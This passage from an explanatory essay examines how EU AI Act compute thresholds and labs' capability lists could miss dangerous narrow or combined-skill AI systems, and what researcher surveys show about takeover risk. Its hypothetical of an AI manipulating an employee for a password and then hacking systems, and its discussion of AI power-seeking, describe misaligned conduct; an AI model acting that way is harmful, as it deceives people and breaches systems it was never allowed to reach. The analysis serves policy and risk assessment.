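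Developers of these models have to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act applied these duties from August 2025 and allowed the Commission to impose fines from August 2026. Particular skills matter when developers assess the risks. The 2025 code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, tells them to consider hacking, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In effect, the rules select models by breadth and computing power, then require their developers to look for specific dangers.

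A dangerous specialist could fall outside these rules. Suppose a company used 2 × 10^25 operations to train a system only on code and network traffic, and the system became a superhuman hacker that could do nothing else. It would exceed the computing threshold, but that threshold applies only to general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. But they make an exception for models without significant generality, and they list a model built only to play chess or video games as one that isn't general-purpose.

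The hacker might still be covered if it could follow instructions in ordinary language and do many kinds of programming. If a company made it by retraining a large general-purpose model, the original developer's duties would still apply to the original model. Other parts of the Act cover certain uses of AI, such as safety systems for critical infrastructure, and hacking is illegal in any case. These rules narrow the gap, but the duties to test for dangerous abilities in advance might not apply to a system built from scratch for one dangerous task.

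The computing threshold can also miss a dangerous general-purpose model. It measures how much calculation went into training, not what the model learned, and better training methods can produce the same abilities with less calculation. The Commission's power to designate models helps only if someone notices that a model below the threshold is unusually dangerous.

### What surveys of researchers can show

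Surveys don't show which side of the dispute most AI researchers are on. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers. Their median estimate of the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, was 5%, close to Carlsmith's original estimate. But the question didn't specify whether the AI would be general, so a researcher worried about specialised hacking systems and one worried only about superintelligence could give the same answer.

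A smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), covered the ideas behind the debate more directly. Of the 111 AI experts surveyed, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, one of the main arguments for expecting AI to seek power. Many experts evidently worry about catastrophe without having considered this argument, so their concern can't be counted as support for it.

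Both surveys predate the 2026 break-ins. A more useful survey would describe specific systems, such as one that is superhuman at hacking but knows little else and a broad assistant with average hacking skills. It would then ask how likely each would be to seek power, and how likely to succeed, if someone gave both the same goal and access.

### What each approach could miss

A list of skills can leave out one that turns out to matter. Anthropic apparently had no hacking threshold when it restricted Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's framework would not flag a model that was superhuman only at persuasion. The lists also change as people learn more. In 2024, Anthropic stopped treating an AI's ability to copy itself and adapt as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, because it decided the capability level it had chosen didn't justify them.

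Separate thresholds can also miss dangerous combinations of skills. An AI might be just below the hacking threshold, and good but not exceptional at manipulation. It could talk an employee into revealing a password and then use its hacking skills to reach systems it could not have entered from outside. Bengio and colleagues warn that capabilities may interact in ways that people don't yet understand, which makes it hard to tell when a system has become dangerous.

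A rule based on breadth is better at catching unlisted skills and combinations of skills, since it applies before anyone knows exactly what a model can do. But it may impose heavy duties on a broad model that turns out to be harmless and none on a narrow system that can break into a power grid. Lawmakers could reduce both errors by covering systems that are either very broad or very good at a listed skill. They would still need tests that work on specialised systems, and most current tests were designed for general-purpose models.
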